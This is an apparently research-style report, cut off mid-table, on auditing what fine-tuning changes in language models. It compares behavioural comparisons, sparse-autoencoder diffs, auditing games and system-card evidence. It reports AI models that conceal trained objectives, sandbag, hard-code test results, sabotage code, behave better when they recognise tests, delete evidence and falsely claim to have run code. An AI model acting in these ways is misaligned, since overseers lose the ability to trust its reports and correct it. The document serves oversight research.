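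Every dictionary leaves out part of the activations. Researchers usually report the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces. It was about 77% in Kissane and colleagues' replication, 82% for Jiralerspong and Bricken, 88% for Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, and between 72% and 80% for Delta-Crosscoder. These figures don't reliably indicate how much changed behaviour a list covers. The difference SAE reproduced only 82% of the variation in its own data but closed far more of the gap in output probabilities than the crosscoder did. A record would be more informative if it included how much of that gap its listed latents close.

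## Do internal comparisons tell an auditor more than tests of behaviour do?

An outsider who audits a commercial model usually can't see its weights, activations or full logits. A simpler option is to send the same prompts to the model from before and after fine-tuning and have another language model describe how the replies differ. If this finds as much as the internal methods do, there is little reason to use those methods in a change record.

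### Reading both models' replies

Kempf and colleagues built a method of this kind. They send both models 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, a language model lists the differences between the two replies. Software groups similar differences, and the language model summarizes each group in a sentence, such as "Provides short and concise answers". The method discards a group if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same model.

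They compared this with a method in which a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes all the replies, and its sparse autoencoder shows which latents are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's. Both methods use only the two models' replies, not their activations, so the comparison can't show whether looking inside the two models would have found more.

Kempf and colleagues want a description to hold on new prompts, to be interesting, and to be neither too narrow nor too broad. Three language models rate how interesting and how abstract it is from 1 to 5. A judge model then tests the description on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, it reads a pair of replies and picks the one that fits the description better, or neither, without knowing which model the description is supposed to fit. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge picks a reply. Accuracy is the share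 of those picks that come from the right model.

Frequency and accuracy are worth reporting separately. Suppose "apologises for late parcels" applies to 10% of the retailer's prompts and always identifies the friendlier model on them, while "writes more warmly" applies to every prompt but identifies the friendlier model only 55% of the time. A combined score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), gives both descriptions 0.1, even though the retailer could rely on the first and would learn almost nothing from the second.

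On three pairs of models, the two methods scored similarly on accuracy, frequency and interest, but the language model's descriptions were more abstract. Both methods detected that a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version, a difference Google had not documented. The language model described it as presenting information in an organised way, while the SAE's description referred to the pipe and hyphen characters that draw a table. A direct count confirmed the difference, finding tables in 13.9% of the preview's replies and 0.7% of the stable version's. On a version of Qwen that had learned to give risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, but only the language model detected that the average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

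The team also looked for the tokens on which the two Gemini versions' output probabilities disagreed most. The differences were mostly in formatting, such as one dollar sign or two around an equation. This isn't quite a test of Diff Mining, because Kempf and colleagues used only the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

Both main methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to assume its user is a woman. The model shows this trait when someone asks what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave it much opportunity to do so, and even on those, the original and fine-tuned models both made the assumption in under 7% of replies, with no significant difference between them. Nobody could have found the trait by reading these replies. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed it, though they did not try this, and they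 warn against using either method as a standalone audit.

### Agents that choose their own prompts

One remedy is to let an agent write the prompts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built "diffing agents" that do this. An agent can question both models for up to ten rounds, with up to five replies per prompt from each. The team instructs it to assume that the models are identical unless it finds strong evidence otherwise, and to finish by reporting either one difference and when it occurs, or no difference. The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time.

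This gave nearly 50 findings for each pair of Gemini versions, and those the team spot-checked were confirmed. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helpline numbers when it refused requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man and often called him Elias Thorne. These examples are not a random sample, because another model picked the three most interesting findings for each pair. Still, a service for people in distress would want to know about the change in helpline use, and few testers would think to check for it.

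Google DeepMind also ran tests with known answers. When the two models were identical, the agent seldom reported a difference, and the team expects that a separate agent to check findings would reduce these false alarms further. In other tests, one model had a hidden instruction that applied only under some condition, such as to reply in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agent received full marks on the French example for finding the French replies and estimating that the switch came at a prompt length of about 175 to 180 characters.

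The agent was generally better at identifying the behaviour than its trigger. Goel and colleagues had the same difficulty when they trained a model to describe its own weight changes. The team cautions that the result may depend on its choice of triggers and behaviours. A missing trigger matters a lot to a customer, because a retailer can't tell from the entry "sometimes replies in French" whether its own shoppers will be affected.

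The team then planted subtler changes, such as replies about 10% longer or a different indentation in Python code, and ran a nearly identical agent that saw only the altered model. The agent with both models almost always scored higher. In one run, the single-model agent missed the indentation and reported that the model called nearly every dog and cat in its stories Barnaby. That may be true, but without the other model the agent couldn't tell whether the habit was new. Comparing models therefore helps even without access to their internals.

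The diffing agent also failed on the Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman. It found that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter replies with less formatting, and no longer mentioned being an AI before responding to safety-critical questions. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the choice of model, because its side effects are more noticeable than the trait it was built to have. That is a fair criticism of the test, but commercial updates also change many things at once, and an auditor would have to find the important change among more obvious ones.

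### Testing a description before accepting it

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) try harder to exclude false findings. They group prompts by subject. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies, one from each of the two models being compared, and proposes a description of one difference. A second language model receives this description and a new reply, but not the identity of the model that wrote it, and scores how well the reply fits each model's described behaviour. If the description is accurate, the scores should distinguish the two models' replies.

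With 135 descriptions and the usual 5% threshold, about seven would pass by chance even if the models were identical. Pope and colleagues therefore use a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries among accepted descriptions to 5%. Generating and testing a description costs about nine cents.

They first instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona, testing 36 personas with four runs each. In every run, at least one accepted description matched the persona, even though the prompts were about other traits. This is an easy test, however, because a persona instruction affects nearly every reply. They then studied three real interventions with three sets of prompts. The table gives the average number of accepted descriptions over three runs.

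| Intervention | Prompts about personality and values (135 groups) | Prompts designed to reveal stereotypes (50 groups) | Questions that invite misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts in Llama 3 8B | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Making Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The ten edits had side effects that a fixed test would miss. One of them changed a fact about Tirana, the capital of Albania. After the edits, the model often drifted into Albanian, Belarusian or Soviet politics, and was more willing to justify harm or deception. A conventional test that compared its yes-or-no answers found almost no change.

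The unlearning result shows how much an empty list depends on the prompts. An auditor who used only the questions about personality and values would have reported no change. On the prompts about stereotypes, many of which ask the model to complete a statement about a person or group, the model now left blanks and got more facts wrong. The effect was mild, and even the best description separated the two models' replies only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

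An accepted description often combines several claims about tone, content and attitude, and the test shows only that the combination separates the models. Pope and colleagues say that not every claim has to be accurate. A developer should test each claim separately before entering the description in a change record.

### The auditing game

So far, none of the models had learned to conceal anything. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created that harder situation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), the game in which three of four human teams found what the researchers had planted. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how they trained the model:

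1. The model read invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.
2. Fine-tuning on example answers and then reinforcement learning taught it to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so.
3. Further training taught it to resist questions designed to expose the objective.

In the original study, some unusual prompts still led the model to reveal something about the biases. This happened in 1.2% of samples when Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person text about the assistant. Their interpretability audit used an SAE trained partly on the invented documents.

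Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, using a simpler method instead of reinforcement learning. Both kinds of prompt worked before the model was trained to resist exposure, but almost never afterwards. An automated questioner also failed, even when it was given the secret. But an SAE for the ordinary Llama model, trained without the invented documents, had a latent that was active whenever the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimals or recommending a film. The same latent was active on the invented documents about the biases.

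This is about the best case for looking inside a model, because a single latent linked habits that seem unrelated. The behaviour was visible, so a comparison of ordinary replies would probably have listed the decimals and the film recommendations, but questioning couldn't reveal their common source. An auditor might not have recognised the latent, though, since in the original Llama it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game, so they don't know whether the latent would have helped a team.

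### AuditBench

*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an agent based on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent investigates 56 models, each of which hides one of 14 behaviours. It can always chat with the model, and in most trials it also has one extra tool. It investigates each model 16 times with each tool, and succeeds if any of its ten guesses describes the planted behaviour.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
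|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, in large batches | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, in large batches | 53.2% |
| Completing replies that start with chosen words, in large batches | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the techniques in the first three rows, another language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so much of the gain came from trying many different prompts.

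Steering is the only internal method in the table, and it was the worst of the five internal methods that *AuditBench* tested. Together, the five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, with weaker training in concealment. On models with stronger training in concealment, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

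Most of the models used to test the Activation Difference Lens had learned from narrow sets of documents, which leave unusually clear traces. This helps to explain why the lens looked so much better than prompts alone. *AuditBench* finds a much smaller advantage for internal tools on similar models and none on the others.

Internal tools sometimes gave the agent evidence that it failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. On models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the SAE did help, raising the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, though batches of prompts raised it to 15. A stronger agent might make better use of the internal evidence.

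More basically, these results don't test model diffing, because the internal tools in *AuditBench* examine only the fine-tuned model and never compare it with the original. The closest to such a test is Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter, which scored 59% on the benchmark, level with the best prompting tool in the table. But the two figures may come from different versions of the models, because the *AuditBench* team found a fault in the training data and retrained many of them.

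The fault was in some of the training data for concealment, where an average of 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message in place of the model's answer. The models learned to finish a reply and then invent the user's next message. After correcting this, the team checked three of the retrained models with two diffing methods, Kempf and colleagues' comparison of replies and Minder and colleagues' comparison of activations. The invented messages no longer appeared, but the models sometimes made up facts about themselves, went off topic or, in one case, used a sexual term where it didn't belong. The team published these findings, in effect a small change record, with a warning that the checks could not rule out subtler changes.

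### Behaviour that prompts don't elicit

The main argument for internal methods is that a model may have a behaviour that no tester's prompt brings out. If a tester reads 1,000 replies and never sees the behaviour, the tester can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 0.3% of replies to similar prompts. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had one conversation a week, 0.3% would be 1.5 million conversations a week. When a behaviour depends on a trigger that is missing from the prompts, reading more replies to those prompts won't reveal it.

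In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) provide strong evidence that access to the weights can help an auditor. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the reply. One ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, for example, and another left out obvious risks. For each version, they also trained a control that always behaved well. They tried ten prompting tricks, with 100 replies per trick from each model, but couldn't distinguish the misbehaving models from the controls.

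The researchers then trained each model on 450 blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but allowed only a random 5% of the trainable weights to change. The models that already had the behaviour learned to show it everywhere faster than the controls did. The restriction is essential because both kinds of model learn the behaviour if all the weights can change, and neither does if too few can.

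The method also worked on a model that nobody had tampered with. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. With 5% of the adapter's weights free to change, training on examples of this behaviour had 64% of the effect of unrestricted training. For angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. An earlier large-scale search over prompts had also found the false claims about code but neither of the other behaviours, so a large enough behavioural search can sometimes produce the same findings.

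This method needs the weights, but the evidence it produces is behaviour. The auditor has to supply examples of the behaviour in advance, so the method can't answer the open question of what changed. It also doesn't find the trigger. Kane and colleagues have not established how often it misses a behaviour or reports one that isn't there. On their small models, a run took about 18 minutes on average on one chip. The method could still be a useful test for a specific worry, such as whether an update made the retailer's model flatter angry customers.

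The case for behavioural methods is more practical. A description costs nine cents, far less than training a crosscoder, and a release board can understand "adds helpline numbers to refusals" without learning what a latent is. Behavioural findings also relate more directly to harm. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in test scenarios, and a regulator can see why that matters without a theory of activations.

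On this evidence, an auditor should start with a behavioural comparison and use internal methods to decide where to look more closely. If an internal method suggests a change that no prompt can confirm, the record should include it as an unconfirmed lead, because behavioural tests can't supply that information.

### What a hit rate means for a record

Suppose that one in five updates like the retailer's makes a model more sycophantic, and that a method detects this a third of the time. Diff Mining found traces of roughly that share of the auditing game's 52 biases. Suppose also that the method wrongly flags 5% of the updates that don't increase sycophancy. Out of 1,000 updates, 200 increase sycophancy, and the method catches 67 and misses 133. Of the other 800, it wrongly flags 40 and clears 760.

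The method therefore finds nothing in 893 updates, and 133 of these, or 15%, did increase sycophancy. An empty entry should therefore lower the retailer's estimate of the chance that an update increased sycophancy only slightly, from 20% to 15%. A positive finding is more informative, since 67 of the 107 flagged updates, or 63%, did increase sycophancy. The table shows how these chances vary with the method's error rates.

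| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a change if the entry is empty | Chance of a change if the method reports one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 5% | 15% | 63% |
| 33% | 20% | 17% | 29% |
| 58% | 5% | 10% | 74% |
| 95% | 5% | 1% | 83% |

An empty entry is strong evidence only when the hit rate is very high. The false-alarm rate matters most for positive findings. If it were 20%, most of the reported changes would be false, even though the method would catch as many real ones as before.

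Running several methods has limited benefit. If each finds a third of changes and their misses are independent, an auditor needs eight methods to bring the chance of missing a change below 5%. If each also has a 5% false-alarm rate, those eight would raise at least one false alarm in about a third of the updates that had no such change. In practice the misses won't be independent, because some changes are hard for every method to find. Nearly all the tools in *AuditBench* failed on its hardest models.

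The 58% in the table is *AuditBench*'s best result, but the agent had ten guesses, so the figure can't serve as the hit rate for a record. A record that listed all ten guesses might contain nine false entries. A developer would need to know the hit rate for a list short enough to publish, and the number of false entries in it.

### Which error rates are known

Auditors need to know how often a method detects each kind and size of change, with separate rates for models that conceal what they learned. They also need to know how often it reports a change that didn't happen. Testing this on a model that has had harmless retraining is more useful than testing it on two identical models, because every real update changes something and a hash can already show that two sets of weights are identical.

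Two blind audits have included harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise to find models that hide their abilities during tests. In the first phase, the auditors classified only one of five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent found all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones, though the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

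| Error rate | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Planted changes found | 22% to 58% in *AuditBench*, depending on the tool; all 36 personas for Pope and colleagues |
| False alarms on identical models | Low for Google DeepMind's agents; none in Kassem and colleagues' check of Delta-Crosscoder |
| False alarms on harmless models in blind audits | Three of three for Taylor and colleagues; none of two for Treutlein and colleagues |
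| Unplanned changes missed in commercial updates | Not measured |

The blind audits are too small to give reliable rates. An auditor who wrongly flagged 75% of harmless models would still clear two out of two about once in 16 attempts, and one who caught only half of all saboteurs would find three out of three once in eight. To show with 95% confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 5%, an auditor would have to examine about 60 harmless models without flagging one.

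The last row of the table is the most important for a change record and the hardest to fill. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* names validation and the researcher time required as the two major challenges for alignment audits. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not warned of misalignment so severe, and it has since added tests for the behaviours involved. One miss doesn't give a miss rate, but developers could estimate one by checking, each time a problem appears after release, whether the record for that update had mentioned it.

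## What have developers already published about changes inside their models?

Developers have published very few records of what fine-tuning changed inside their models. Most documents that accompany a new model describe its test results, not what training altered inside it. The main exception is Anthropic's comparison of two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it published with the model in September 2025.

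### From datasheets to system cards

These documents began with *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that every dataset come with written answers to questions such as why its makers created it, what it contains and how they collected it. The idea came from electronics, where components come with datasheets.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed documenting trained models with a card of nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (such as the groups of people a model may treat differently), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The first section covers the model's version and how it differs from earlier ones. One of the paper's sample cards presents two versions of a toxic-comment detector side by side. Model cards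 have had a place to describe changes between versions from the start, but a developer can fill it with one sentence.

Many developers leave parts of their model cards empty. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Developers filled in the training section most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

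The large AI companies now publish system cards, which are much longer than model cards and also cover the safeguards around a model. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. The companies are still not consistently open. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers score developers on what they disclose. The average score was 58 out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed some criteria and added companies.

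Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is well over 100 pages long, but its description of the training process covers post-training in only two sentences, which name two techniques, reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback. Elsewhere Anthropic mentions a new safety training pipeline with "specification updates, revamped data pipelines, and retooled algorithms". An auditor couldn't tell from these passages what examples Anthropic used, or how many.

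Developers report changes between versions mostly as pairs of test scores. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.29% of clearly harmful requests, compared with 98.22% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. In Anthropic's behavioural tests, Sonnet 4.5 was also less emotive and less positive than other recent Claude models, and the company acknowledges that some of this was accidental. A side effect like this is useful to include in a change record.

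### Two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The comparison of the model's internals is in section 7.6 of the card. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, this was the first white-box audit (one that examines a model's internals as well as its replies) of a frontier model before release.

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and checked that it worked about equally well on other snapshots. It then ran an early post-training snapshot and the final model on the same texts, and ranked the autoencoder's latents, which it calls features, by how much their average activation differed between the two models. OpenAI's persona study began in much the same way, but OpenAI already knew which behaviour it wanted to explain.

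The texts came in eight sets. Four tested for misalignment. One contained synthetic honeypots, invented situations that tempt the model to do something wrong for its own benefit. The other three involved blackmail, sabotage of research and financial crime. Two more sets asked for the model's opinions and tested for sycophancy. The last two, random pretraining documents and generic chat questions, served mainly as controls.

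Several latents related to fake or fictional material were among the ten that had risen most on the misalignment tests. This table gives each latent's rank on each test, with a dash where the latent was not in the top ten. Anthropic concentrated on the first four latents listed.

| Latent | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
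| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Anthropic concluded that the model had come to represent these scenarios more strongly as artificial. The honeypot column is the best evidence for this because Anthropic measured those activations only on the prompts. On the other three tests, it also included the model's replies, so a latent for fake content could have been active simply because the model had just written that the situation looked like a test. However, only two of the four latents appear in the honeypot column.

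In the controls, activations on pretraining documents barely changed. Activations on chat questions changed a great deal, but most of the latents involved represented conversation formatting, such as the colon after "Human". An auditor who saw only the misalignment tests could not separate such general effects of post-training from changes specific to those tests.

On the sycophancy test, latents for explanatory and encyclopedic writing rose. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain facts instead of reliably agreeing with users, which would fit its lower sycophancy in behavioural tests. But the second-largest rise was in a latent labelled "Helpful, accommodating assistant responses", which a suspicious reader could take as a sign of more sycophancy, so the labels alone don't show what the model learned.

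Anthropic highlighted two of the latents that fell most on the misalignment tests. One represents mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters, and the other represents attempts to make a model play a misaligned AI. Anthropic takes these decreases as a sign of real improvement. On the questions about opinions, a latent for AI self-reflection fell most, so post-training may have made the model less inclined to reflect on itself when asked.

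Anthropic also used logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the differences between two models' outputs, to compare the final Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier snapshot and with Claude Sonnet 4. Even without amplification, the final model was more likely than either to call a honeypot a test. Amplification made such remarks more common and often moved them earlier in the reply. In one scenario, where the model could alter or delete files in its own interest, Sonnet 4.5 didn't identify the scenario as a test, but the amplified version did.

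Amplification also made the model blunter. It sometimes answered a user's factual error with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic infers that pushing training against sycophancy too far may make a model rude. A release board could use such a warning, because the problem may grow in the next round of training.

### Steering the model away from suspicion

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it would with real users. Anthropic noticed that its models rarely did anything harmful after saying that they were being tested. To find out whether unspoken recognition also affected behaviour, Anthropic tried to suppress it and observed what the model did.

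The team chose 14 directions in the model's activations. Ten came from the autoencoder, including the four latents above. The other four came from subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another, for example "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". The team then steered against each direction at every token.

| Test | Replies that mention a test, before steering | Misaligned actions before steering | Highest rate after steering | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
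|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not reported |

Steering against any of the directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots, but for most directions it raised the rate of misaligned actions only to between 1% and 5%, or not at all. In one case, the model played an assistant that had been leaking its company's techniques and had a chance to delete the evidence. Normally it refused emphatically, without mentioning a test. With one direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

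Steering can also make a model behave badly just by disrupting it. Anthropic therefore repeated the honeypot test with ten random latents, scaled to the same size as the chosen ones. The random latents reduced mentions of tests less than the chosen ones did and produced no misaligned actions, which makes disruption a much less likely explanation. However, Anthropic did not scale the four directions derived from pairs of prompts to that size, so the random latents are a fair control only for the directions from the autoencoder.

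The 8–9% is the highest result from 14 attempts, and Anthropic had adjusted the steering strength to get visible effects without making the model incoherent, so it is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave with real users. The smaller increases are weak evidence. With 100 prompts, a single misaligned action raises the rate by one percentage point, and a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

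Anthropic then ran the experiment on an earlier snapshot, which mentioned tests less often and misbehaved slightly even without steering. Suppressing the directions increased its misbehaviour more than the final model's, in some cases beyond Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Anthropic concludes that growing awareness of tests explains part of the improvement during training, but that the model also improved in ways that do not depend on it. This is the most useful result in the section for a change record because it compares how both snapshots behave when the same mechanism is suppressed.

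### Reading the section as an auditor

The best-supported claim is that certain latents became more active on certain test scenarios between the early snapshot and the final model. But Anthropic doesn't say how early that snapshot was. If it dates from well into post-training, the comparison leaves out everything that changed before then.

The evidence that these latents helped improve the test results is weaker. Anthropic argues that the rise of the latent for fake content during training probably explains some of the improvement, because that latent held back misbehaviour in the steering tests. The team also looked for this relationship without steering, in 1,000 replies to the honeypots from the early snapshot. Among replies that did not mention a test, the four latents distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance, so they may contribute but explain little of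 the variation between replies.

Anthropic also reports that none of the latents the comparison surfaced related to deception or secrecy. This is close to claiming that the comparison caught every relevant change, and the company rightly adds that the experiments are "far from airtight". The comparison used one dictionary from one layer, and Anthropic published at most the top ten latents for each test. A latent for deception could have ranked too low to be published or been missing from the dictionary.

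Anthropic says it can't exclude other explanations. A direction might combine awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, so suppressing it would directly make the model less ethical. Anthropic considers this less likely because the prompts it used to find the directions don't mention good or bad conduct. In the case of the deleted files, steering might simply have damaged the model's reasoning. Anthropic also says it doesn't yet understand the mechanism.

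People outside Anthropic could repeat very little of this. A customer could send honeypots to Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 and count how often each model's replies mention a test. But nobody without the weights could check the rankings or the steering results, and the early snapshot was never on sale. The UK AI Security Institute examined Sonnet 4.5 before release and found that its ability to recognise tests when asked was not especially high compared with earlier models, so Anthropic suspects that training made an existing ability more prominent.

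Anthropic also chose the snapshots, the layer, the test scenarios, the steering strength and which latents to investigate further. In the table, a latent for sexual roleplay rose more than any other on the financial crime scenarios and was in the top ten on two other tests. Anthropic's researchers labeled it by hand but didn't discuss it or include it in the steering experiments. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as a misleading label. An auditor would still want to know why it was left out, since the latent for fictional content appeared on only one list and was both discussed and tested with steering.

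Anthropic says that the honeypots closely resemble scenarios it used in training, which may help to explain the main finding. A model trained on invented dilemmas might well learn to recognise them, so an auditor would need to know about that training to interpret the change in the latents.

### What Anthropic's later cards compare

Anthropic ended the section by recommending that white-box audits become a standard part of pre-release safety testing. In its 2026 cards, Anthropic uses model internals extensively, but more often to look for particular problems than to find out what training changed.

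Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview comes closest to repeating the comparison. The company had seen early versions of the model take reckless actions, such as searching a computer's memory for passwords. To find out whether post-training had caused this, it collected transcripts of misbehaviour, cut each one just before the bad action, and had both the pretrained and final models continue from there. Cheating on tasks and exceeding instructions had increased most during post-training, while deception and destructive actions had decreased modestly.

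Explaining these changes from the model's internals was much harder. Anthropic found that a latent's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training, so a rise or fall in its activation didn't show how it had affected the behaviour. Anthropic also found no clear relationship between how strongly latents affected behaviour and how much their activation had shifted. This weakens the kind of argument Anthropic had made about Sonnet 4.5, as well as any change record that lists latents as causes because their activation rose. Searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the bad behaviour worked better in some cases, but outsiders can't do that either.

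A latent's label can also mislead about its effect. Mythos Preview had a latent labeled as unsafe and risky code, which was active while the model searched for passwords. Strengthening it made the model stop searching and refuse the task as unsafe. Weakening it also stopped the search, but because the model did the task by ordinary means instead. An auditor who read that this latent had risen might reasonably expect the model to write more risky code, when it might actually refuse more often.

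The same card introduced large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning. In one training exercise, the model was supposed to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the tool to do so, and it emptied them instead. A latent for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model considered emptying them. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong could encourage worse behaviour elsewhere. Developers can use this kind of monitoring to learn what a round of training may have reinforced, although it doesn't compare two snapshots.

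Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports a search for signs that the model was representing a grader, meaning whatever would score its work. A natural language autoencoder described the model's activations at 50 random tokens in each of tens of thousands of training episodes. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions mentioned a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's text did. Anthropic calls the evidence preliminary and notes that the 5% figure is an average over post-training, so it may not hold for the released model.

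Anthropic also repeated the steering test on Opus 4.8. Suppressing the model's awareness of tests again increased misbehaviour, but so did steering with unrelated control directions, to a lesser degree. All the steering also measurably reduced the quality of the model's output. The clear difference between suppressing test awareness and steering with the controls in the Sonnet 4.5 honeypot test may therefore be hard to reproduce on other models.

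In June, Anthropic released one set of weights as two products with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes much wider monitoring. Probes, which are simple detectors for chosen concepts, ran on every transcript during most of post-training. The *System Card* also reports that the model's awareness of graders increased during training. This compares the model at different points in training, but only on a concept Anthropic chose in advance, so it could not reveal an unexpected change.

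Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published later that month, treats the subject much more lightly. It includes what the company calls a lightweight measurement of whether the model could distinguish tests from real use. One sentence in the card's more than 140 pages, in a discussion of a factual knowledge test, mentions that monitoring had flagged the training run as unhealthy in its second half and that this may have affected the results. An auditor would have wanted a comparison of snapshots from before and after the problem.

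Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again uses a natural language autoencoder. Another Claude model used it to investigate transcripts that monitoring had flagged. In one transcript, the model claimed to have tested strategies for a computer game ("in my runs v2 wins decisively") without running anything, and the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations referred to an invented experiment. All the activations came from a single early snapshot, so the analysis does not show what later training changed or whether the released model still has the problem.

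| Model | Comparison across training | Main other uses of internals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Open-ended, early snapshot against final model | Steering against awareness of tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Pretrained model against final model, for reckless actions | Monitoring training, explaining incidents, steering |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | None in the work on awareness of tests and graders | Monitoring training, steering |
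| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Growth of one chosen concept, awareness of graders | Monitoring most of post-training, steering |
| Claude Sonnet 5, June 2026 | None in the work on awareness of tests | Lightweight probes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | None in the white-box section | Describing activations in flagged transcripts |

None of the 2026 cards in the table has a section on which latents changed most between two snapshots. Anthropic now uses model internals much more than it used to, but in these cards monitoring for known concerns has replaced the open-ended comparison that would best suit a change record. The difficulties with Mythos Preview may be part of the reason. Monitoring also has a practical advantage, because it can reveal a problem while there is still time to fix the training.

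The cards now give less detail about the training itself. The Sonnet 4.5 card has two sentences on post-training, but the 2026 cards have only one, which gives the aim of post-training without naming any technique.

### Other developers, and what customers see

OpenAI's persona study and Google DeepMind's work with diffing agents also compared versions of the companies' own models. Both were research projects rather than sections of a system card, so neither is a precedent for reporting internal changes when a model is released.

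On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 5.5 with Sonnet 5 in a short, plain-language summary for customers who don't want to read a system card. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, the newer model did better on seven of eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery and false claims to have finished a task. But it was slightly more likely to give wrong answers to factual questions, and less likely to stick to its beliefs under pressure. A retailer deciding whether to switch could use these findings to choose which of its own tests to repeat. The description of post-training is again a single sentence, so the retailer would not learn what Anthropic did to produce the changes.

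## How could a record mislead?

A change record can mislead its reader even when every statement in it is true and the investigator is honest. The investigator has to choose which two models to compare, what to run them on and which results to report, and sensible people would choose differently.

### The choice of baseline

Suppose the retailer's developer produces the friendlier model in one long training run and saves a snapshot halfway through. The developer then tests the snapshot and the finished model in 1,000 conversations each, all with a customer who has misread the refund policy, and counts how often the model agrees with the customer. The finished model agrees in 24% of its conversations.

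| Baseline | Rate for the baseline | What the record could truthfully state |
|---|---|---|
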